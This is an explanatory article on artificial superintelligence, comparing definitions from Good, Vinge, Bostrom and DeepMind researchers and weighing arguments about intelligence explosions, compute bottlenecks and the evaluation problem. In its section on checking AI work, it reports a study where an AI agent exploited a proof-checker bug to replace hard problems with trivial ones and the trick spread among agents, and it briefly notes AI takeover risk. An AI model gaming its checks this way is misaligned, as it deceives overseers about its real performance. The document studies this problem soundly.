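# Artificial superintelligence: whether it is a distinct stage, what it might solve and what it might disrupt

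## What is meant by artificial superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed people at virtually all cognitive tasks, such as proving a theorem, drafting a treaty or diagnosing an illness. AI is the general name for computer systems that do such tasks at any level of skill. Nobody has built an ASI, and the people who use the term in company plans, petitions and research papers do not all mean the same thing by it.

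Artificial superintelligence (ASI) differs from both narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI handles one task or a few related tasks, as a chess program or a spelling checker does. It can be better than the best people at those tasks and useless at everything else. AGI is AI that is roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. An ASI would have the same breadth as an AGI but be far more capable than humans across that range.

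Researchers also disagree about what AGI means, and this affects what they mean by superintelligence. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology and compares nine definitions of AGI or similar concepts. One, from the charter of the AI company OpenAI, describes autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Another counts the chatbots of 2023 as AGI because they can discuss almost anything. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *What are AGI and superintelligence?* (Anthony Aguirre) sets a much higher one, under which "full" AGI performs essentially every human cognitive task at or above the level of the top experts, which no single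 human can do. Aguirre's AGI is close to what other writers call superintelligence, so claims such as "AGI is here" and "ASI is near" mean little unless the reader knows which definition the speaker is using.

### From Good to Bostrom

The British mathematician Irving John Good first carefully defined the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He described an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that such a machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Until it arrived, he expected the best intellectual feats to come from people and machines working very closely together. He guessed that the machine would be a very large artificial neural network, fluent in ordinary language, that learns from reward and correction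 much as a child does. That guess holds up well sixty years later.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge widened the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), naming four routes to superhuman intelligence: a thinking computer on its own, large computer networks together with their users, people joined very closely to computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind that merely runs faster than ours, from "strong superhumanity", which requires more than speed. As an example, he doubted that a dog's mind run at enormous speed would produce a single human insight, even after a thousand subjective years.

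The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to give the word "superintelligence" its present meaning. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and skill in dealing with other people among these fields, as well as creative work in science. The definition leaves open whether such an intellect is a computer or living tissue, and whether it is conscious. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, quotes a slightly different wording from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This wording doesn't mention the *best* brains, though the book still implies that comparison.

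In the same book Bostrom described three forms that a superintelligence might take:

- A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, in the wording of *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum. This is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity.
- A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects. According to the same wiki's *Collective superintelligence*, their joint performance across many very general domains must vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system.
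- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, as *Quality superintelligence* has it, "qualitatively much more intelligent". It can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, however long they have.

*Superintelligence 5*, the notes of a reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates the difference between speed and collective superintelligence with the task of quickly finding a fact on the internet. A person who works at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one, because the task does not divide well. Collectives do best where the work splits into parts that can be done at the same time, though their members must spend effort communicating. According to the notes, nobody knows what it would mean to multiply quality by ten. Bostrom held that the forms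 differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at straight away, but share the same "indirect reach", since any one of them could in time build the others.

### How many tasks, better than whom, by how much

A definition of ASI has to specify how broad the system's abilities must be, which people it must outperform, and by how much. Most definitions specify one or two of these and use only a vague adverb for the rest.

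Descriptions of superintelligence differ in how many tasks they cover, even within one organisation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, launched the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) to call for prohibiting the technology for now. The accompanying text describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers to "most cognitive tasks". A system that beats everyone at mathematics, programming, law and medicine but cannot run a school could well fit the second description but not the first.

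Morris and colleagues classify AI systems on a grid of breadth and performance. Breadth is either narrow or general. Performance is ranked by level: Level 1 equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person, Levels 2, 3 and 4 reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults with the relevant skill, and Level 5 outperforms everyone. ASI is a general system at Level 5. A system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, though Morris and colleagues don't specify how many count as "most". They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are considered generally intelligent despite gaps in their abilities. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that generality comes in degrees, so a choice between narrow and general is too crude. They propose five steps, with mastery of the majority of human task domains as the fourth and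 mastery of all of them as the fifth. The difference between those two steps is nearly the same as the difference between the institute's two phrasings.

Any list of tasks raises a further problem for ASI. Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), classifies the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. That approach suits AGI, but an ASI might also do things no person does, which a list of human abilities would leave out. Morris and colleagues suggest decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals as examples.

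Definitions also differ on whether a superintelligence must outperform the median person, the best person in each field, a large organisation, or humanity's pooled expertise. A system better than the best human in every field would already be unlike any human, because the best mathematician is not also the best diplomat. But it could still be worse than an aircraft manufacturer at designing aircraft. Aguirre therefore requires a superintelligence to outperform collective human expertise. The *Statement on Superintelligence* uses the phrase "all humans", which could mean each person individually or everyone together. The first reading is more natural, but the wording allows both.

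The margin gets the least attention. Good wrote "far", Bostrom "much" and later "greatly". Level 5 in the grid of Morris and colleagues has no margin at all, and a win by a hair would do. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) is unusual in putting a number on it. For each family of tasks it takes the average quality of the AI's work, $q_A$, and that of a team of human experts, $q_H$, and divides the difference by its standard error:

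$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{\sigma_\Delta}, \qquad \sigma_\Delta = \frac{\text{sd}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here sd is the spread of the task-by-task differences and $n$ is the number of tasks in the family. The AI passes a family when $m$ reaches a threshold such as 2, and superintelligence requires passing all the families tested, along with conditions on self-improvement. However, $m$ measures how sure one can be that the AI has a lead, so a tiny lead can pass if there are enough tasks. With a spread of 10 points and 10,000 tasks, the standard error is 0.1 points, so a lead of 0.2 points is enough, which is much smaller than most people have in mind when they hope for or fear superintelligence.

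*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the fullest definition. It uses AGI for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. An ASI has superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, and it exceeds large collectives of human experts as well as individuals. The paper compares it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform them in at most a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, for example, it would have about one year to better the result of 200,000 years of expert labour.

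The definition fixes the available technology at 2010 because better tools make people more capable, so a standard based on "what people can do" would otherwise keep rising. At the extreme, people could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task. Ten years would not be enough to do this starting from 2010 technology.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, which they call "human obsolescence". Under this definition, a system is an ASI when it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of people. Vinge proposed in 1993 that chess tournaments admit teams of a person and a computer, and the definition would be met, for chess alone, once such teams did no better than the computer by itself. Genewein and colleagues rejected this as their working definition because it sets the bar higher, possibly much higher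 if people can keep amplifying themselves with AI, and because it could wrongly suggest that people would have no role. Even if people could contribute no useful thinking to such a system, someone would still have to use it to produce results that people find worthwhile.

| Definition | How many tasks | Better than whom | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | All intellectual activities | Any individual | "Far" |
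| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | The best human brains | "Much smarter" |
| Morris and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks | Every individual | None |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "All humans" | "Significantly" |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | All tested families of tasks | Teams of experts | A statistically reliable lead |
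| Aguirre | All domains | Collective human expertise | "Far" |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks and domains | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts over ten years | A better result, about ten times faster |

### Hard cases

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's leading Go players, is clearly too narrow to count as artificial superintelligence. Morris and colleagues place it at Level 4 in the narrow column of their grid, and its successor AlphaZero at Level 5 in the same column. Genewein and colleagues rule AlphaGo out by name. A pocket calculator is also too narrow. Ten thousand such programs bundled behind a single menu, one for every known task, would be broad and superhuman. The bundle still would not qualify as general on the grid, because generality there includes learning new skills, and nobody can prepare a program in advance for every future use.

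Corporations can do things no individual can, but in 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from superintelligence because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Superintelligence 5* adds that organisations are slow compared with their own members. When someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee reacts at the speed of one person, and whatever intelligence the company contributed went into its procedures months before. Under the DeepMind definition, corporations are instead something a superintelligence must outperform.

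A million copies of an average office worker, running as software, would not seem to count as a superintelligence on Bostrom's 1998 wording, because no copy is smarter than the best human brains, unless the crowd itself counts as one intellect. They could count under his 2014 category of collective superintelligence, and also under the definition of Genewein and colleagues, who allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances and judge it by results. Those results would depend on the task. A million tireless clerks could check every contract in a country, but it is much less clear that they could find a proof that needs an idea none of them is able to have. Vinge's example of the dog raises the same doubt. One participant in the reading group's discussion pointed out that the world has perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as in Mozart's day, but not a thousand Mozarts.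 Another replied that earlier generations had already used the easiest ideas, which would explain the shortage without any limit on collectives. Digital copies, unlike a human crowd, can share what they learn directly, though they would presumably share their blind spots as well. A million average workers therefore probably fall short of the DeepMind definition, because "virtually all tasks" includes tasks that cannot be divided among them.

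A person using AI can be treated either as a candidate for superintelligence or as part of the human standard a candidate must beat. Vinge counts such a person as a candidate. He thought in 1993 that someone with a doctorate and a good computer could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. That combination is superhuman, though only partly artificial. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. They give a sensible reason to allow them sometimes, which is that a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is what the car would replace. But if tools are always allowed, each advance in AI raises the standard that AI must meet. The 2010 cut-off avoids this problem, but it means a system could qualify as an ASI by beating the experts of 2010 and still have no edge over a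 company of its own day that uses good AI itself.

The strongest models of December 2026 are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI by their definition. Their examples include a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. On single problems of this kind, a model may already beat what a research field managed in a decade, but its abilities are not broad enough to count as superintelligence. Under the looser phrase "most cognitive tasks", it is less clear whether current models qualify, because the answer depends on how one counts tasks and there is no agreed list of them.

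The case for calling such models AGI is much stronger. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* that the systems of that time were generally intelligent by any reasonable standard and that any exact threshold is arbitrary (Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, 2026). Philosophers replying on Daily Nous objected that the argument infers intelligence from behaviour alone and gives too little attention to agency, the capacity to form and pursue one's own goals. Most definitions of ASI avoid this dispute by considering only what a system can do, but applying them means checking a long list of abilities.

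### Why the category is speculative

Since nobody has observed an ASI, every description of one is an inference from something else. The firmest inferences come from theory. Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to score an agent $\pi$ by its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Each $\mu$ is a task environment, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward the agent can expect to collect there, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. A theoretical agent named AIXI achieves the highest possible score by construction. Genewein and colleagues use this to argue that intelligence forms a continuum with a known upper end, and that even an ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since it would still be subject to limits from physics and the theory of computation.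 The theory is less informative about what anyone can build, because AIXI is incomputable and real machines can only approach its score. Genewein and colleagues do not use the score literally to measure people or products. The score also averages over tasks nobody cares about. It can be restricted to tasks people do care about, but a hard restriction would destroy many of the optimality guarantees.

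Predictions of when superintelligence will arrive rest on extrapolation. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, though he labelled this an opinion, and he was wrong. Vinge projected the trend in computer hardware and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Bostrom estimated the brain's processing power at between $10^{14}$ and $10^{17}$ operations per second and asked when supercomputers would match it if their speed kept doubling every 12 to 18 months. He expected superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. The periods Vinge and Bostrom gave have not yet ended.

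The DeepMind paper extrapolates effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Each year, hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.5 times, investment grows 2.5 times and algorithms improve 3 times. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. If the trends hold for ten more years, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion. Expecting an ASI from this growth requires a separate assumption, because ability might grow in proportion to compute or only with its logarithm, and the paper leaves that open.

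Descriptions of what an ASI would be like rely almost entirely on analogy. Of the time just after superhuman intelligence arrives, Vinge wrote, "I have only analogies to point to", and he compared it to the rise of humankind. Quality superintelligence is explained by a similar comparison, as intelligence that would stand to people as people stand to other animals. Aguirre suggests that dealing with an ASI would resemble negotiating with a more advanced civilisation. These analogies convey that a difference in kind is conceivable, but they are weak evidence that there is another such step above human intelligence, since the step from ape to human is a single case and nobody fully understands what it consisted of. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is his book's thin treatment of what intelligence is. This criticism applies most strongly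 to quality superintelligence, because one can at least imagine measuring the speed or number of minds.

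## The case for a distinct stage above human ability

Besides comparisons with dogs and apes, there are three more direct arguments for expecting machines to go far beyond people: that nothing about the human level would stop machines from improving, that AI will speed up AI research until ability rises very fast, and that something changes in kind once people can no longer check a machine's work. Even if all three are right, superintelligence might be just the upper part of a smooth scale. To be a separate stage, it needs a boundary, such as a sudden rise in ability or a point where people have to deal with machines differently.

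### Human ability is not a ceiling

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ability far above the human level is possible.
2. Computers escape several limits of the human brain, and their advantage grows with computing power.
3. The limits that bind every machine lie well above human ability on most tasks people care about.
4. So AI will not stop at the human level as long as computing power and algorithms keep improving.

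Chess and Go programs already establish premise 1 for single games. For general ability, Genewein and colleagues rely on the Legg-Hutter measure, which gives each task environment $\mu$ a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A 10-bit environment has a weight of $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit environment about one in a million. An improvement in the 10-bit environment raises the score as much as an improvement a thousand times larger in the 20-bit one.

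AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and assigns higher probabilities to shorter ones. It updates these probabilities as it observes more, then picks the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. People score lower than AIXI, so the scale extends above the human level, and it is continuous, with no threshold at that level.

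But nobody can compute a person's score on this measure, so nobody knows how much room there is above it. $K$ also depends on the language the programs are written in. Changing the language can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, even if the interpreter that translates between the two languages is only 20 bits long. Mathematicians often ignore this because the interpreter's length is fixed. Two agents with the same score can be good at quite different things, and some critics deny that intelligence has a single scale. Computable approximations of AIXI improve with more computing power, but the simple ones need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

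Premise 2 rests on six advantages of digital minds that Genewein and colleagues list:

- Input and output speed: a language model can take in several books in seconds.
- Processing speed: more hardware can make each step of thinking faster, or run many lines of thought side by side.
- Memory: current models already memorise large parts of the internet, and their working memory can be far larger than a person's.
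- Independence from particular hardware: an AI can move to a faster or more economical computer, perhaps even while it is running.
- Exact copying: a copy includes everything the original has learned, so an operator can back up an expert, pause it, or start a thousand more when there is work for them.
- Shared experience: identical copies can pool the changes that learning makes to their internal settings. People have to squeeze what they know into words first.

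All six grow with computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Even if the best models never improved again, anyone could eventually afford to run workloads that only the richest companies can afford now.

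The main objection to premise 2 is that these are mostly advantages of quantity, and some of them may get in the way of quality. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep abstractions because they communicate so slowly. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of raw data has less need to summarise the world in a few concepts, and may never learn to. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the paper, suggests a related "abstraction barrier", in which systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. It seems highly unlikely that a modern model trained on the usual quantity of text, all of it from before Newton, would arrive at general relativity.

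That thought experiment is a weaker objection than it looks, because no single human with pre-Newtonian knowledge would have succeeded either. Success took many generations of people with telescopes, clocks and universities. A fair comparison would give a large population of AI researchers the same instruments, and nobody has tried this. Current systems have found new things, including a proof of finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. But Genewein and colleagues point out that one can class such results as exploration within concepts that people supplied. The barrier may still exist, and it would limit an individual system more than a large group.

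Premise 3 concerns the limits that even a superintelligence would face. Some are set by physics. No signal travels faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite region with finite energy can hold only so much information. Moving matter also takes time and energy. Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately have to run in real time. For example, a field trial of a crop lasts a season, no matter how intelligent its designer is. Measurements are never perfectly precise, which limits how well anyone can predict systems like the weather.

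There are also mathematical limits. According to complexity theory, some large problems cannot be solved exactly in any practical amount of time. Even with unlimited time, no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

Humans already reach some of these limits. An attentive adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no superhuman level exists for that game. No computer will play provably perfect chess, because the tree of possible games is too large, yet chess programs beat every human by using good approximations. For most tasks that matter, nobody knows where the limit is. Genewein and colleagues concede that the known limits don't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate of pre-industrial times. The practical limit for machines is still likely to be above human ability, since it would be a strange coincidence if the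 two matched exactly. But this doesn't establish a boundary between stages, because a system could pass the human level on one task after another without anyone noticing a change of stage.

### AI that improves AI

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, a more careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He distinguished human-level AI, AI above the level of the most intelligent human, and AI as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument goes roughly as follows, with the proviso that no disaster or deliberate decision prevents it:

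1. People will build AI at the human level.
2. That AI, or people using the same methods, will produce AI above the human level.
3. Each generation will design a better one, and the gains will not shrink away.
4. So there will be AI far above the human level.

The argument depends most on premise 3. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, improvement never stops, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Good wrote that there would "then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some essential input runs short.

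Economists can express the disagreement as a growth law. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the standard form:

$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

$A$ is the level of AI technology, $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which it rises, $R$ is research output and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling research output doubles the speed of progress, but if $\lambda$ is 0.5, doubling it multiplies the speed by only about 1.4. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

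Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that each doubling of $A$ doubles the research those chips can do. $R$ is then proportional to $A$, and the growth rate $g = \dot{A}/A$ becomes

$$g = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Everything depends on whether $\lambda-\beta$ is positive or negative, because each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$. With a first doubling of 12 months, the law gives these times:

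| $\lambda-\beta$ | First three doublings | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5 and 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 0 | 12, 12 and 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 12, 17 and 24 months | 75 years |

In the top row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 41 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the growth law must fail before then. Genewein and colleagues expect such growth to bend into an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows at what level it would flatten.

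**How large the returns are.** $\lambda-\beta$ is positive when the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, the "returns to research", is above 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the evidence on whether it is as inconclusive. Tadepalli collects published estimates, with central figures of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52, and most of the other ranges also include 1.

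An explosion is possible with these numbers, but they don't suggest a very sudden one. Since $\lambda$ cannot exceed 1, a gap of 0.5 requires returns of at least 2, which is higher than any of those central estimates. At returns of 1.07, even with no duplicated work, the doublings would only shrink from 12 months to about 11.5 and then 11, and the series would take more than 22 years to end. These times scale with the first doubling, so if a large number of AI researchers cut that to one month, the same series would end in under two years.

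The simple law also treats quality and quantity as interchangeable. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does. Tadepalli's own model therefore divides research into tasks and sets two conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware. First, AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, or people become the bottleneck. Second, AI must become cheaper to run fast enough, or the same pool of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks. Recent data suggest that AI comfortably meets the first condition but only barely meets the second. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that draw values from the plausible ranges, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Better data on how fast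 models become cheaper to run would alone remove 45% of the uncertainty.

Cunningham and colleagues use a different calculation, which puts the present loop below the threshold. They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. By their rough figures, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by 15% for the loop to sustain itself. The current figure is only about 9%, based on an estimate that probably overstates how much AI now helps researchers. They expect the current figure to be rising.

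The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect less growth: good ideas become harder to find, a process can go no faster than its slowest essential step, growth runs into physical limits, and large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in performance.

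The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from computer chips. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that a company could multiply its artificial researchers by 18 within hours by taking chips away from other work. At their estimated tenfold annual growth in effective compute, the increase would take a little over a year at constant cost. Their reply deals well with the supply of research effort, but it is weaker for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, where better algorithms have to provide the whole increase. At threefold growth a year, that would take more than two and a half years.

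Thorstad's other objections vary in strength. Physical limits will end explosive growth, but not necessarily near the human level. His objection that extra computing power brings only modest gains is stronger. If ability rises by one step for each doubling of $A$, a thousandfold improvement adds only about ten steps, though in the top row of the table those steps would come faster and faster. Bottlenecks seem the most serious of his objections, because the simple law leaves them out.

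**Whether computing power is a bottleneck.** AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as time to think. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far one can replace the other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek up to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, from how each company's mix of staff and computing changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. If $\sigma$ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing better experiments, but if it is below 1, extra researchers end up waiting for chips.

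Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which means thinking can replace computing quite easily. They then counted experiments close to the size of the largest current models, which need more computing as the models grow. This gave a $\sigma$ of about zero, which means extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. In that case, software alone could cause an intelligence explosion only if ideas became easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible.

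The data are not sufficient to show which of the two models is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had no real figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. If that share changed over the years, the estimate from large experiments could be badly wrong. Which model is right matters more than the exact value of $\lambda-\beta$, because one allows an explosion and the other nearly rules it out, at least while the number of chips stays fixed.

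The number of chips won't stay fixed, because more capable AI brings in revenue that buys more of them. Cunningham and colleagues show that this wider loop can sustain acceleration even where the software loop alone can't. They expect it to be slower, because companies have to build factories and power stations. Funding may also run out if the economy doesn't grow fast enough.

Even a real acceleration in AI progress might be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, each responsible for half the cost, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if the cost of that process fell to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues also think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities than in broad ones. Programming and mathematics give quick, clear feedback, so AI could become extraordinary at optimising its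 own code while improving much more slowly at running a hospital. That would be an intelligence explosion in some sense, but it would not produce a superintelligence as Bostrom or Genewein and colleagues define it.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, objects that nobody had seen a system keep improving itself in the sixty years since Good's paper, and that the industry was spending more and more for smaller annual gains on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. The shrinking gains are weak evidence, because gains on any test shrink as scores approach 100%. The point about self-improvement was reasonable in November 2025 but is now dated, since AI contributes substantially to AI research. But nobody has yet observed a self-improvement loop that runs without people and keeps accelerating.

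If such a loop worked, its effects would extend well beyond AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. Societies would then have little time to get used to AI slightly better than people before they faced AI that was much better. This is the clearest sense in which self-improvement could create a separate stage. The scale of ability would still be continuous, but the world would pass through the middle of it very quickly.

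### When people can no longer check the work

The remaining argument concerns people as much as machines:

1. Developers can improve an AI, and users can rely on it, only with feedback that separates good work from bad.
2. Far above the human level, people cannot provide enough of that feedback.
3. Automatic feedback fails in ways that its designers do not foresee.
4. So passing the level that people can check changes how AI develops and how far anyone can trust it.

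Genewein and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the evaluation problem. Developers need tests that measure general ability, give frequent numerical feedback, and work without a human solution for comparison, but nobody knows how to build them. The group's definition of ASI illustrates the problem, because testing it literally would require tens of thousands of experts to work for ten years on each task. They admit that people might not recognise an ASI even if they were given one.

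Weak tests hide progress and also reward cheating. An AI under strong pressure to score well will find whatever the test doesn't cover. Genewein and colleagues describe a study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. When the problems became too difficult, one agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. A system that used such a checker to improve itself would get better at cheating while its scores showed excellent progress.

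Premise 1 is hard to dispute, but the feedback doesn't have to come from people. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined who had won. This also weakens premise 2. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, and a sound proof checker can confirm a proof that no person could have found. People can also rank programs that outperform every human by having them compete with each other, as they do with chess engines today.

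These methods suit tasks with a definite answer or a winner. They help far less with a plan for reforming a pension system, where the results take decades and people disagree about what counts as success. But people can't properly check human experts on such questions either. Patients routinely trust surgeons whose work they can't judge, relying instead on training, records and other surgeons. Superintelligence would differ in that no human could judge its work.

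The proof-checking study also offers some evidence against premise 3. Several agents pointed out the cheating to the others, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think the group could have contained the cheating if these agents had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters. So AI might help to check AI, provided that the checkers don't join in or let the others persuade them. But one study of one kind of task is not much to rely on, especially if a missed failure could lead to an AI takeover.

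Of the three arguments, this one comes closest to showing a difference in kind, but the boundary it describes is uneven. People lost the ability to judge the best chess moves long ago, with little consequence, because they could still see who won. They will lose it for other tasks at other times. This argument also works against the argument from self-improvement. If nobody can tell whether a new system is better than the old one, the loop may stall or go wrong at about the point where it was supposed to accelerate.

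### Four routes and seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, and AI could take several at once. The most familiar is scaling, which means using more computing power, larger models and more data. Past gains from scaling have been fairly predictable, and some apparent jumps in ability may result from how tests are scored. Scaling alone has a poor record on problems where the number of possibilities grows extremely fast, which is why chess programs rely on selecting which moves to examine as well as on speed.

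Another route is a change of method, such as a new kind of network or a new way of learning. It could produce a real jump, but it is almost impossible to forecast.

Groups of AGIs could also form a superintelligence, as an automated corporation or through a market of AI services. No individual system would have to exceed human ability, and the group would get stronger gradually as its owners added members. Human organisations need layers of managers because communication limits them, whereas an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly. But copies of one model may be too similar to do more than divide up the work.

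The last route is recursive self-improvement, which includes AI rewriting its own code. AI can also produce better training data for its successors, as AlphaZero did with its own games. Specialised agents can also save resources by dividing their labour, then use them to add more agents and specialise further.

Seven frictions could slow or stop progress along these routes, and each has a possible remedy:

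| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of data | High-quality text may run out within the decade | Simulations, practice and data that AI generates |
| Cost and resources | Money, chips and energy cannot keep growing at the present rate | Income from AI and greater efficiency |
| Limits of neural networks | Large pretrained networks may never reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with the help of AI |
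| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of cheap artificial researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human concepts may not form new ones | Learning directly from the physical world, or large groups of AIs |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can measure general ability above the human level | AI that helps to write tests and check results |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to limits on AI | Competition between companies and between states |

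Genewein and colleagues treat the size of every friction as an open question, but they suggest that research becoming harder may be only a minor friction and that a shortage of data need not be a fundamental obstacle. Models that train repeatedly on their own raw output get worse, but they may get better if they first use extra computation to improve that output. Deliberate slowdown is the one friction that people can choose. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

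### A separate stage or a continuum

The advantages of digital minds make it likely that AI will exceed people by a growing margin, but they support only a continuum, with no level at which a different kind of system begins. The same is true of scaling and of groups that grow one member at a time.

Self-improvement supports a separate stage only if the acceleration is strong and extends to broad abilities. Current estimates leave that open, because returns to research close to 1 are compatible with an explosion, steady growth or a slowdown. Resolving the dispute about computing power could settle the question either way. If the acceleration is weak or narrow, progress is again a continuum, though perhaps a steep one.

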